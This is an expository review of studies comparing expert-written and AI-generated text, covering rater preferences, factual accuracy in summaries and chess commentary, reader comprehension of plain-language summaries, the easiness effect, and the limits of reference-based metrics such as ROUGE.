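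Legal work provides less evidence. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* were fairly good at telling better work from worse, but Claude had written all of it, so the result doesn't show whether they would prefer a colleague's memo to Claude's.

Expert judges therefore tend to reject generated text when it contains faults they are trained to notice, such as a wrong drug or a clichéd image. When those faults are rare, or the human text lacks detail, they often prefer the generated text, as lay raters do. This pattern explains the reversal after fine-tuning and the two medical results. It fits OpenScholar less well, because judges sometimes criticised its choice of papers but still preferred its answers overall, evidently because they decided that wider coverage made up for the fault.

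### Faults and tastes

An expert judge may disagree with a lay rater because the expert noticed a fault that the lay rater missed, which is a reason to trust the expert. They may also disagree because they want different things from the text, in which case it matters who the text is for.

Some faults are plain once someone points them out. An Italian reader who overlooked a grammatical error in one of Farrell's stories would probably accept that it was an error, even if it hadn't spoiled the story. But readers who notice that a story states its theme can still disagree about whether this is a fault. One may be glad of the explanation, while a graduate of a writing programme may think it ruins the ending. The critic Mark McGurl, whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite, says that "show, don't tell" was a slogan of American writing programmes in the 1940s and 1950s, and argues that such principles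 reflect the changing beliefs of their time. An expert who applies one of them is expressing a professional taste that other readers need not share.

Agreement among experts isn't conclusive either. The MFA judges were close in age, lived in the same country and had mostly attended similar programmes. They might have agreed because they all saw the same faults, or because their teachers had given them the same preferences. They were also judging their peers' work, written by people who had learned to write for readers like them. A panel of romance editors or retired novelists might have liked different passages.

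People who judge the same texts under the same instructions can also disagree even when none obviously knows more than the others. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared titles from ten leading general medical journals with ChatGPT's alternatives. They chose ChatGPT's title in 61.8% of 1,049 comparisons, but five raters preferred the published titles overall. Raters are unlikely to miss much in a title because it is so short, so some of this disagreement is probably a matter of taste.

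A win rate can't distinguish a rater who knowingly values ease over accuracy from one misled by ease. As in the weighting model, both can choose the generated text, but only the misled rater would switch after seeing the errors.

Researchers could tell such raters apart by having them choose a text, read an expert's comments on both, and choose again. Some people would switch just because an expert had told them to, so the researchers would also need to test comments that pointed out no real faults. If lay raters mostly kept their first choice after being shown real errors, their preference would be a matter of taste. The fiction experiments didn't include a second choice of this kind, so the share of lay raters who would have changed their minds is unknown.

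Repetition across texts doesn't fit neatly into either category. There is nothing wrong with opening a story "in the heart of the" forest, and someone who reads one such story may enjoy it as much as any other. The phrase becomes tiresome when story after story uses it. Expert judges often notice this first because they read more, but lay readers may also grow impatient after reading a lot of generated fiction. An experiment in which each person reads only one story can't detect this.

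## Is the preferred text accurate and complete?

A preference for generated text is weaker evidence of quality if that text contains more errors than the expert's or leaves out more of what matters. Ratings alone can't show whether it does, because even expert judges overlook some errors, so researchers also check the texts themselves. They can measure *precision*, the share of a text's statements that are true, and *coverage*, the share of the important points that it includes. A text can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a summary of a long report that consists of two true sentences has perfect precision but very little coverage.

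### The claim that summarization research was nearly finished

Summaries are easier to check than most texts because the checker has the source document. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) compared human-written summaries with summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The five tasks were to summarise single news articles, groups of articles, dialogue and computer code, and to summarise English news in Chinese. For each task, two graduate students compared summaries of 50 texts in pairs and chose the better summary overall from each pair. On every task, the raters preferred the language models' summaries to the human ones.

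Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary. About 70% of the recent papers they sampled mainly proposed a new method and tested it on standard datasets, and they saw little point in more papers of this kind.

Besides measuring preference, they recruited annotators to look for *hallucinations*, which they defined as statements that the source does not support. The annotators found 43 in GPT-4's summaries and 151 in the human ones. Some contradicted the source, and others added information that it did not contain. The numbers below are calculated from the totals and percentages in the paper.

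| | GPT-4: contradictions | GPT-4: additions | Human: contradictions | Human: additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Groups of articles | 3 | 2 | 17 | 45 |
| English news in Chinese | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Dialogue | 3 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Computer code | 6 | 3 | 5 | 41 |
| Total | 26 | 17 | 44 | 107 |

Most of the statements counted against the human writers were additions. Some may have been false, but others may have been facts the writer knew from elsewhere. In one example, a news article said that a death at a Disneyland car park was the second of its kind in several months, and the human summary said three months. Pu and colleagues count this as an error, although a journalist who had covered the earlier death could have known the date.

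Without the additions, GPT-4's summaries still have fewer errors than the human ones (26 against 44), mostly because of the summaries that cover several articles. For computer code, where the human summaries had looked very inaccurate, the two are almost equal.

The references had other weaknesses. Pu and colleagues built their test sets the same way as older collections, such as the one made from CNN and Daily Mail highlights, and one reference was just three headlines in a row. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it prompted a direct reply.

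### A reply with newer models and longer texts

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. They used five collections:

- Chinese web novels, with synopses by human editors
- scientific papers, with news articles about them for the general public
- groups of news articles on the same event, with a combined summary
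- recorded conference talks, with the abstracts of the papers presented
- European Union laws in 24 languages, with their official summaries

Crowd workers judged summaries of 1,820 texts. For each text, three workers saw the source and six summaries in random order, without knowing that a person had written one of them. They scored every summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and then ranked all six by overall quality.

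The human summaries won between 66% and 90% of their pairings with the models. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT-5.4 and Claude on coherence. The workers evidently noticed that these two models wrote more smoothly, but still ranked the human summaries higher. Length can't explain the human lead, because the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources.

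Liu and colleagues also used the five models as LLM judges, leaving out each model's scores for its own summaries. These judges favoured the human summaries even more strongly, in 70% to 95% of pairings.

### Added background counted as error

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies made human writers look less accurate than they were. In those studies, checkers compared each statement only with the source document and counted anything not found there as a hallucination. An expert who correctly explained a term for lay readers could therefore be marked wrong. For example, a lay summary's correct explanation of Zika RNA and a model's false statement about Marburg virus would both count as errors if neither appeared in the abstract.

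Checking summaries only against the source paper can reverse a comparison, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an expert's lay summary contains 14 statements from the paper, 5 that add correct background, and 1 that is false. A generated summary contains 16 statements from the paper and 4 false additions. If researchers check only the paper, the expert's precision is 14/20 (70%) and the model's is 16/20 (80%). If they also consult outside sources, the expert's precision rises to 19/20 (95%) and the model's stays at 80%.

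Liu and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They used four programs that split each summary into *atomic claims*, single statements that can be true or false on their own, and looked for evidence both in the source and on the web. Human summaries scored higher than machine summaries with all four programs, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the web search, the human articles about scientific papers scored 0.689, below all five models, which averaged 0.741. The writers of these articles had the most reason to add background because they were writing for the general public. In the other four collections, the human summaries kept a lead of about 0.06 even without credit for background.

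The references are public, so the web search may return a reference itself, or a copy of it, as evidence for its own claims. That could inflate the human scores, but it can't explain the human lead in the four collections where the source alone was enough.

Automatic checkers also make mistakes, and all four programs used GPT-5.4 to extract and verify the claims. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that GPT-based checkers are influenced by what the model learned in training. It also found that adding random sentences from the source to inaccurate summaries often raised automatic scores as much as correcting an error did. In the study by Liu and colleagues, this flaw would probably have helped the models, whose summaries were longer and followed the source more closely.

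For plain-language medical summaries, *PlainQAFact* (2025) proposes using a classifier to separate sentences that simplify the source from sentences that add an explanation, such as what a bronchodilator is. The program then searches for outside evidence only for the explanations. This gives writers credit for correct background without excusing invented facts.

### Why the two studies disagree

Human summaries did much better in 2026 than in 2023, even though better models should have made them do worse by comparison. Liu and colleagues changed many other things at once, but their additional experiments help narrow down the causes.

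The references are one likely cause. An official summary of a law is a much better example of summarising than a row of headlines. Liu and colleagues paid 81 crowd workers to write 120 new summaries, using the same instructions as the models and taking up to two hours for each. With these summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew in all five collections. The researchers suggest the models may have seen the older, public references in training, which would have hidden part of the gap.

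The freelancers whom Zhang and colleagues hired in 2023 only tied with the model, but they wrote 50-word summaries of news articles. Many of the texts in the newer study were far longer, and length seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues divided the scientific papers into thirds by length, the human lead in informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest third and 0.54 for the longest. A writer can fit most of what matters in a short article into a summary, but has to choose carefully what to include from a long paper.

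The instructions to the models are a less likely cause. On 120 texts, Liu and colleagues replaced their detailed instructions with a single sentence, asked the models to list the main claims before writing, or had them revise a first draft. The table gives the share of comparisons that the human summaries won.

| Instructions | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
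| Detailed, as in the main study | 71% | 68% | 42% | 49% |
| One sentence | 75% | 74% | 50% | 53% |
| List the main claims first | 66% | 65% | 42% | 54% |
| Revise a first draft | 69% | 64% | 44% | 56% |

Listing claims and revising drafts helped the models a little on content, but human summaries still won about two thirds of those comparisons.

Liu and colleagues put more weight on the question raters answered, arguing that raters who give only an overall preference may let fluency hide weak content. But when their raters ranked the summaries by overall quality, the human summaries came first. These raters had just scored informativeness and faithfulness, which may have made them think harder about content. In the 2023 experiment by Hosking and colleagues, however, looking for errors first did not lead raters to rank the references higher. Liu and colleagues had no second group that ranked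 the summaries without scoring them first, which would have shown whether the scoring affected the ranking.

The raters were crowd workers whom Liu and colleagues had selected for judging as experts do. Only 167 of the 787 people who took the qualifying test passed, because their scores on 20 sample texts had to agree closely with those of an expert with a doctorate in the field. The researchers later excluded raters whose scores drifted too far from the others'. The rankings are therefore good evidence of quality by expert standards, but weaker evidence of what ordinary readers would like.

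Even these raters can't have checked everything. Some of the Chinese novels may have more than 100,000 characters, and few people would read that much before scoring six synopses.

The careful selection, better references and longer sources probably all contributed to the human lead. The study disproves the general claim that models had surpassed human summarisers, but it doesn't show that a person would beat a current model at summarising a short news story.

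### Chess commentary checked claim by claim

Chess allows a stricter test of accuracy, because a computer can determine which moves are legal and which pieces are under attack. In the 2024 chess study, raters had to judge correctness themselves. Hebbar and colleagues built ACT-Eval, a program that checks commentary with chess tools, and tested six models on 325 moves. For 125 of the moves, they had grandmaster-level annotations from a textbook by Irving Chernev and an online study of the 2026 Candidates Tournament. The other 200 came from positions where a model of human play predicted that people might make mistakes.

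ACT-Eval works as follows:

1. A language model splits the expert's annotation into atomic claims and drops general advice. Hebbar and colleagues discard annotations that contradict a chess engine, and chess experts review the remaining claims.
2. The language model splits the generated commentary in the same way, and divides compound claims into smaller statements.
3. GPT-5.4 checks these statements with more than 15 tools, which can list legal moves, find attacked squares, play out a sequence of moves or ask an engine for an evaluation.
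4. GPT-5.4 compares the generated claims with the expert's and counts how many of the expert's points they include.

Each claim has to include the moves that lead to it. An annotator might write that White can capture a bishop "after the expected Nh5", but nobody can check this without knowing which move came before it.

In one example, a commentary claimed that moving the queen to e4 centralised it, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared an advance along the e-file. Checks with the tools showed that only the first claim was true, because the queen did not attack b4 and a pawn blocked the file.

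The models had to explain each move to an intermediate player. Four of them wrote commentary both with and without the chess tools. In the table, the error rate is the share of checkable statements that were false, and coverage is the share of the expert's points that the commentary included.

| | Error rate without tools | Error rate with tools | Coverage without tools | Coverage with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
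| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | – | 16.0% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | – | 13.9% | – |

Tools greatly reduced the errors, especially in judging whether a move was good. Without them, GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad, close to the true number of 41, but only 5 of those 39 were bad. With tools, it found all 41 and wrongly called only two others bad.

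However, GPT-5.4's coverage didn't improve, and the best result was only 60.9%. In one position, a queen check forces White's king to move, after which Black can sacrifice a rook and win White's queen. One generated commentary correctly praised the check and described Black's attack in detail, but didn't mention the rook sacrifice. Its individual claims were defensible, yet it included neither of the expert's two points. A learner might find it convincing and still not know why the move wins.

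The true error rates are probably somewhat higher than those in the table. Four experienced players checked 50 claims without seeing ACT-Eval's verdicts. They agreed with 83% to 94% of its decisions to reject a claim, but with only 14% to 57% of its decisions to accept one. The program did reject some valid claims, though, because GPT-5.4 misread the tools' results. The coverage figures are probably too low, because the program was stricter than human players about what counted as mentioning a point. Coverage also doesn't count sound ideas that the expert didn't mention.

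More importantly, Hebbar and colleagues did not measure how well another expert would do. A second grandmaster might also mention only some of the first one's points and make occasional errors. The results show how often these models were wrong and how much of one expert's explanation they missed, but not how far they fell behind human commentators in general.

The developers have since released newer models, which may do better. How researchers present the position can also make a large difference. Hebbar and colleagues gave the models each position in FEN, a notation that lists the pieces in one line of text. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to work out the position after a move. It scored 47.4% when it saw the board as a grid of characters and 3.9% with FEN. Some of the small models' errors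 in commentary may therefore come from difficulty reading the notation. The researchers also trained small models to predict legal moves and the resulting positions, and report that this improved the factual grounding of their commentary.

### High marks for mostly false commentary

An LLM judge without chess tools can easily miss such errors. Hebbar and colleagues scored 500 generated commentaries with both ACT-Eval and the LLM judge from the 2024 chess study. That judge is given an engine's analysis and a human comment but doesn't check individual claims. ACT-Eval marked at least half of the checkable statements as false in 264 of the commentaries. The LLM judge still gave 39.8% of these commentaries at least 4 out of 5 for relevance and 25.0% at least 4 for completeness.

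A false comment can be relevant to the move, so a high relevance score isn't necessarily a mistake. The completeness scores are harder to defend, because a mostly false explanation is unlikely to contain all the important points. The human raters in 2024 were similarly lenient towards unaided GPT-4o.

Fluency may be part of the reason. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), LLM judges saw answers with the reasoning behind them. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning with unrelated true statements, almost all the judges became less likely to accept the answers. The researchers infer that smooth reasoning leads judges to accept wrong answers. The LLM judges in the summary study had an easier task because they could compare each summary with its source.

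### Wrong answers that programmers preferred

People can prefer a wrong answer even when they have the means to check it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) examined answers from the free version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. They found errors in 52% of the answers. Hardly any of the errors in the code were syntax errors, which a programmer might spot at a glance. Most came from faulty logic or misused functions, which are harder to see without running the code.

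Twelve programmers, mostly students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from the site that the questioners had accepted. They had 20 minutes for up to eight questions and could run code and search the web, but not look up the original answers. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated the human answers as more correct, so they chose well overall. But 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

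That figure needs context because Kabir and colleagues had chosen eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. If the programmers had picked among its answers at random, about 63% of their picks would have been wrong. The small sample doesn't show that errors made an answer more attractive, but there is no sign that the programmers preferred ChatGPT's answers only when they were correct.

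Twelve participants in a study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven of them said that logical, thorough and readable explanations had made them believe a wrong answer. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Familiarity with the topic made no significant difference to how often participants missed errors, though with twelve people the study could have detected only a large effect. Current models answer programming questions far better than GPT-3.5 did, so the study's error rates are out of date, but plausible errors in well-explained code are still hard to spot.

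### When preference and accuracy part

Raters are most likely to prefer the more accurate text when they have the source, enough time and a competing text to compare. The crowd workers in Liu and colleagues' study had all three, and they ranked the more accurate summaries higher even though some of the others read better. A competing text especially helps raters notice omissions. A chess player who reads an expert's note about a rook sacrifice can see that the generated commentary left it out, but someone who reads only the generated commentary has nothing to alert them to the omission.

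When two texts seem equally accurate, style can decide which one people prefer. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judged comments by a person and by an AI system on language that demeans disabled people. They agreed with each about equally often, but 43.9% preferred the AI's comments overall and 23.4% preferred the person's. The researchers attribute this to style and structure. Such a preference is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the AI's comments were more accurate.

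People are most likely to prefer an inaccurate text when its errors are plausible and take effort to check. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a check of 50 conversations in which users had chosen between AI answers. Only 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book title by a real author. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the model until it made something up. Most of the other conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, where preference can be a sensible guide even though it reveals little about accuracy.

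## Do readers understand more?

If generated text serves readers better, they should learn more from it or make better decisions after reading it. Readers can also like smooth but misleading text and find it just as clear, so preference ratings can't distinguish text that helps them from text that only seems to. Tests of understanding can therefore provide evidence that ratings don't. Accuracy checks aren't enough either, since readers can misunderstand a text in which every sentence is true.

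### How researchers measure understanding

Researchers can measure understanding in several ways:

- Questions about the text, usually multiple-choice. Readers who can still see the text have to find and interpret the answer, while those who can't also have to remember it.
- Recall, in which readers write down what they remember after the text disappears.
- Retelling, in which readers explain the main points in their own words and a grader scores the explanation for accuracy.
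- Decisions, in which readers use the text to choose what to do. Readers of a marine forecast could say when they would unload a supply boat, for example, and researchers could compare their choices with the actual weather.

Any of these measures of understanding can accidentally favour one text. Questions drawn from the expert's summary give that summary an advantage, because the generated one may leave out the answers. A recall score that counts words shared with the text rewards readers for repeating phrases they don't understand.

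A reader's rating of clarity doesn't measure understanding, because people don't notice everything they have misunderstood. Someone who reads that a drug "halves the risk" of a stroke, and wrongly concludes that it helps half of all patients, will still find the phrase clear. In *Video abstracts and plain language summaries are more effective than graphical abstracts*, Bredbenner and Simon (2019) gave 538 people comprehension questions and separately asked how well they thought they had understood.

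### Plain-language summaries of medical research

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested how well people understood biomedical lay summaries. They randomly chose 50 abstracts, along with their human-written lay summaries, from a collection that some of the team had helped assemble in 2022. GPT-4 then wrote six more summaries of each abstract. Four of the prompts each asked for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), a fifth asked for all four, and a sixth set no particular goal.

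The 150 readers were Mechanical Turk workers without medical training. Each read only one of the seven versions, for up to 20 abstracts. They answered three multiple-choice questions on each summary, about the study's motivation, methods and results, and rated how simple and coherent it was. They then wrote down what they remembered without looking at the summary. Finally, they compared the summary with the abstract and rated how informative and faithful it was and whether it added useful background.

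Readers rated the human and generated summaries about equally, except that the version written for informativeness scored significantly lower on background. But readers answered the multiple-choice questions significantly more accurately after reading the human summaries. Guo and colleagues show the size of that difference only in a chart. Recall did not differ significantly. Three readability formulas misleadingly scored all the generated versions as easier to read than the human one.

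The result has some weaknesses. The 150 people were spread over seven versions, an average of about 21 each, and every comparison used the same group of people who read the human summaries. If that group happened to read more carefully, the human summaries would have had an advantage over all six generated versions. Llama 3 wrote the questions and the researchers reviewed them, but the paper's description of the method doesn't specify which text the questions were based on. The human summaries were also the shortest, which may have made the answers easier to find.

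In this study, readers who rated a summary one standard deviation higher answered about 3 to 5 percentage points more of the questions correctly, so the ratings were of some use as a measure of understanding. But they did not show that readers had understood the generated summaries less well. Readers' judgments of their own knowledge were even less reliable, since those who called themselves experts on a topic had the lowest accuracy.

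### Summaries of papers in a science journal

In *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) reached the opposite conclusion with papers from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal. *PNAS* authors write a short "significance statement" for readers outside their field. Markowitz gave GPT-4 the abstracts of 800 papers and asked it to write these statements, with a prompt based on the journal's guidance. GPT-4's statements were 0.58 standard deviations simpler than the authors' on an index of common words, writing style and readability.

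To test comprehension, Markowitz recruited 250 adults in the United States and used 20 pairs of statements. Each person read five statements on different papers, with the author's or GPT-4's version of each chosen at random. Readers answered one multiple-choice question about each statement and then, on a separate page, summarised the study in their own words. Google's Gemini wrote the questions to be answerable from either version. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored the summaries for accuracy without being told which version each person had read.

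| | After GPT-4's statement | After the authors' statement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined comprehension score | 0.19 | −0.22 | < 0.001 |
| Accuracy of readers' own summaries | 0.92 | 0.72 | < 0.001 |
| Multiple-choice answers correct (estimate) | 65% | 60% | 0.112 |

The percentages in the last row are converted from what appear to be log-odds in Markowitz's statistical model. The combined score adds the other two measures after putting them on a common scale, and its clear advantage for GPT-4 comes mainly from the readers' own summaries. Even there, the choice of text explained only 2.8% of the variation in scores. The multiple-choice difference could easily be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a real gain. Detecting a 5-point difference reliably would take roughly 1,470 independent answers per version, and Markowitz had about 625.

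Readers felt they understood the generated statements much better, rating their understanding almost a full point higher on a seven-point scale. This is a large increase compared with their gain on the questions, which was five percentage points and uncertain.

### Comparing the two results

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. On multiple-choice questions, one found a significant advantage for human text and the other a small, non-significant advantage for generated text. To score free writing, Guo and colleagues counted the words that readers' answers shared with the summary, whereas Markowitz had models judge whether the answers were right. Those models were from the same family as the one that wrote half of the statements, so they may have favoured answers that echoed its wording.

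The choice of texts probably matters more. Guo and colleagues chose their abstracts at random, but Markowitz picked the pairs in which GPT-4 used many more common words than the authors did. His experiment therefore shows what happens when the generated text is much simpler than the original, which wasn't true of a typical pair.

The human texts were also written for different readers. Guo and colleagues used summaries for the public, while a *PNAS* significance statement is for scientists in other fields. In *Making Science Simple*, Goldsack, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a classifier to label sentences from PLOS journals and found that background made up 58% of the lay summaries and 35% of the abstracts. A model has less to add to a lay summary than to one for scientists. Neither the Guo result nor the *PNAS* result establishes a general advantage for human or generated text, and both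 are for GPT-4, which is now old.

### Personalised summaries from a newer model

A newer model did better against expert-written lay summaries, although it also had readers' questions to work from. In *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 adults without medical training each read summaries of six reviews of medical evidence. For the first three reviews, they read the plain-language summary published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. For the other three, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the abstract, then read a summary that the model tailored to their questions.

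Average comprehension scores rose from 9.03 to 9.83 with the personalised summaries (p = 0.009), a gain of about 0.38 standard deviations of the readers' individual changes. Twenty-seven people scored higher, 13 lower and 10 the same. The questions probably didn't favour the model, because the researchers designed them to be answerable from the plain-language summary alone.

But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the text's quality. Before reading the personalised summary, people had already discussed the research with a chatbot, which gave them more time with the subject and a chance to clear up confusion. They also always read the Cochrane summaries first, so practice may have helped them with the personalised ones. The fairest conclusion is that the conversation and the summary together taught people more than the expert's summary did alone.

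Readers rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities, by 0.17 to 0.45 points out of 5. But these ratings barely correlated with their comprehension scores (0.08 at most), which weakens the case for evaluations that collect only opinions. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, assessors found about two thirds of the generated summaries acceptable for publication, compared with only a third of the human ones. This is useful evidence of what editors and lay assessors approve of, but not of what patients would learn.

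Better comprehension scores also don't guarantee that readers learned only true things, because a test about a study's motivation and results doesn't penalise readers for remembering a false explanation. In a separate automated test, Chan and colleagues checked the explanations that GPT-5.2 added to the source material. They found support for 64% of the added claims in ordinary summaries, but 49% to 54% of those in personalised ones. The check used five short passages from the medical literature, so an unsupported claim wasn't necessarily false.

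### Simplified versions of difficult texts

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment. The Google researchers had Gemini simplify 31 passages from sources such as medical papers, contracts and financial news, and told it to keep the information intact as far as possible. They then randomly assigned 4,563 people without training in the subject to read the originals, the simplified versions or both.

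Readers of the originals answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, and readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2% correctly. The gain was about as large when people couldn't look back at the text. For medical papers, the gain was 14.6 percentage points. One original passage described a lung disease using the phrases "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma" and "diffuse interstitial fibrosis". The simplified version explained that emphysema damages the air sacs and that fibrosis is scarring, and the share of readers who could say what happens to the lungs was 38 percentage points higher.

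This is strong evidence that generated explanations can help people who lack the background a text assumes. It doesn't show that a model explains better than an expert, because the medical papers were written for specialists and no expert rewrote them for the public. Readers also became significantly more confident about passages on biology and on literature and philosophy. Guidroz and colleagues describe no gain in accuracy for those passages, and they conclude that confidence is a poor substitute for a test of comprehension.

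### The easiness effect

Simple explanations can also make readers too sure of themselves. After reading an easy text about science, lay readers agree more with its claims and feel less need to consult an expert, which psychologists call the *easiness effect*. In two experiments, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012, *The seduction of easiness*) found that easier versions of scientific arguments persuaded readers more and left them more confident in their own evaluation.

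A later experiment, described in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017), found the same effect with real articles. Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues asked 73 people in Germany to imagine that a friend wanted to know whether a health claim was true, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Participants read two articles from the popular press and two written for experts, each about a different claim. They found both types credible, but after reading the press articles they agreed more with the claims, were more confident that they understood the issue, and were less inclined to say they needed an expert.

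*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) tested whether the effect depends on what readers already believe. The participants were 43 students who were convinced that humans cause climate change. Each student read four texts, two that fitted this belief and two that attributed climate change to natural causes. The difficult versions used technical terms and abbreviations, and the easy ones replaced them with familiar words. The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

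| | Fits belief, easy | Fits belief, difficult | Contradicts belief, easy | Contradicts belief, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Trust in own judgment | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to consult an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

Easy wording made a clear difference only when the claim fitted the students' beliefs. The study was small, and the evidence that these beliefs changed the effect of wording on agreement with the claim fell just short of significance (p = 0.066).

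Readers of the easy texts agreed more and were more confident. They may also have understood more, but Scharrer and colleagues did not test this. In *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth*, 166 lay readers understood psychology research more correctly from plain-language summaries than from abstracts, and the study also found signs of the easiness effect. A reader who has understood more can reasonably be somewhat more confident. Scharrer and colleagues object that understanding one short text doesn't give people the background to judge whether its claim is true.

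Evidence from false claims supports this objection. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025) describes an experiment in which easy versions of scientific misinformation persuaded readers more than difficult ones, even with a warning that fact-checkers disputed the content. In their own study of 179 participants, Salzmann and colleagues found this easiness effect in animated videos. A video designed to counter such biases did not reduce it.

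None of these experiments compared a model's writing with an expert's. But language models readily replace technical terms with familiar words, so a generated explanation could both teach readers more and make them too willing to judge the claim without help.

### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would have the same people read expert and generated texts written to one brief, and record both their ratings and what they learned. It could work as follows:

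1. Experts and a model summarise the same papers for the same intended reader, at the same length. The experts have enough time and experience of writing for the public.
2. Specialists check every summary for errors. Other specialists, who have seen none of the summaries, write questions from the original papers.
3. Each person reads expert summaries of some papers and generated summaries of others, in random order and without knowing the source. Across the whole group, every paper appears equally often in both versions.
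4. Readers rate each summary, answer the questions, say how sure they are of each answer, and make a decision for which the paper supports one option over the others. Some return a week later for another test.

The choice of experts affects how a model compares. Goldsack and colleagues found that, by one readability formula, readers needed about 11 years of schooling to understand summaries by professional editors at the journal *eLife*, but nearly 15 for summaries that researchers wrote of their own PLOS papers. A model that outperforms busy researchers might therefore still do worse than these editors.

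Asking readers how sure they are would reveal whether their confidence is justified:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of correct answers

Suppose readers of the expert summaries are 60% sure of their answers on average and get 60% right. If readers of the generated summaries are 75% sure and get 75% right, they have learned more and their confidence matches their accuracy. If they are 75% sure but still get 60% right, they have learned no more and are overconfident.

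Decision tasks should include cases where the right choice is to ask an expert. For example, a patient might read a summary of a drug that is safe for most people but dangerous with another common medicine. If the summary explains the drug well but leaves the patient feeling no need to call a pharmacist, it could do harm even if the patient answers every question correctly.

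## What happens to automatic scores when expert text is the reference

Tests with readers are slow and expensive, so researchers usually score generated text automatically, often by how closely it matches a human-written reference. This works well when the reference is better than the generated text, but if the generated text is already better, improving it further can lower its score.

### How ROUGE compares two texts

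ROUGE is a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for evaluating summaries. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts the words that a generated text (the output) shares with the reference. Researchers use this count to calculate three numbers:

precision = shared words / words in the output

recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the output contains words that the reference lacks, and recall falls when the output omits words from the reference. F1 is high only when both are high.

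Suppose an expert's reference on the Zika virus has 12 words:

> Evidence conflicts on whether Zika RNA in breast milk represents infectious virus.

Output A repeats all 12 words and adds 12 words of background:

Evidence conflicts on whether Zika RNA in breast milk represents infectious virus. Laboratory tests also detect genetic fragments, which cannot make a baby ill.

Output B repeats 9 of the 12 words and adds nothing:

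> Evidence conflicts on whether Zika RNA represents infectious virus.

| | Shared words | Words in output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 12 | 24 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Output B | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Raters who need the background would prefer A, but B gets the higher F1 even though it doesn't mention breast milk. An output that kept only half of the reference's words and added nothing would tie with A at an F1 of 0.67, since its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.5.

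Researchers could rank A first by using recall alone, but A would then get the same score whether 12 of its words were explanation or nonsense.

### Why a better text can score lower

When a metric scores text by its similarity to an expert reference, an exact copy of the reference gets the highest possible score. Changing the copy can't raise the score, even if the change supplies a missing explanation or corrects a mistake.

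Ranking texts by their closeness to the reference can still work when they are all worse than the reference, but it can fail when some are better. Suppose we could measure quality on a single scale from 0 to 10, and the reference scored 8. Texts that scored 3, 5 and 7 would be 5, 3 and 1 points away, so the best text would also be the closest. But texts that scored 7.5, 9 and 10 would be 0.5, 1 and 2 points away, so ranking them by closeness would put the worst first and the best last.

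Length alone can limit the score of a text that raters like. In the 2024 chess study, the full system's comments were nearly twice as long as the forum references. At that length, a comment that contained every word of the reference would have an F1 of only 0.71. The 2018 model's much shorter comments could reach 0.73, although raters liked them less.

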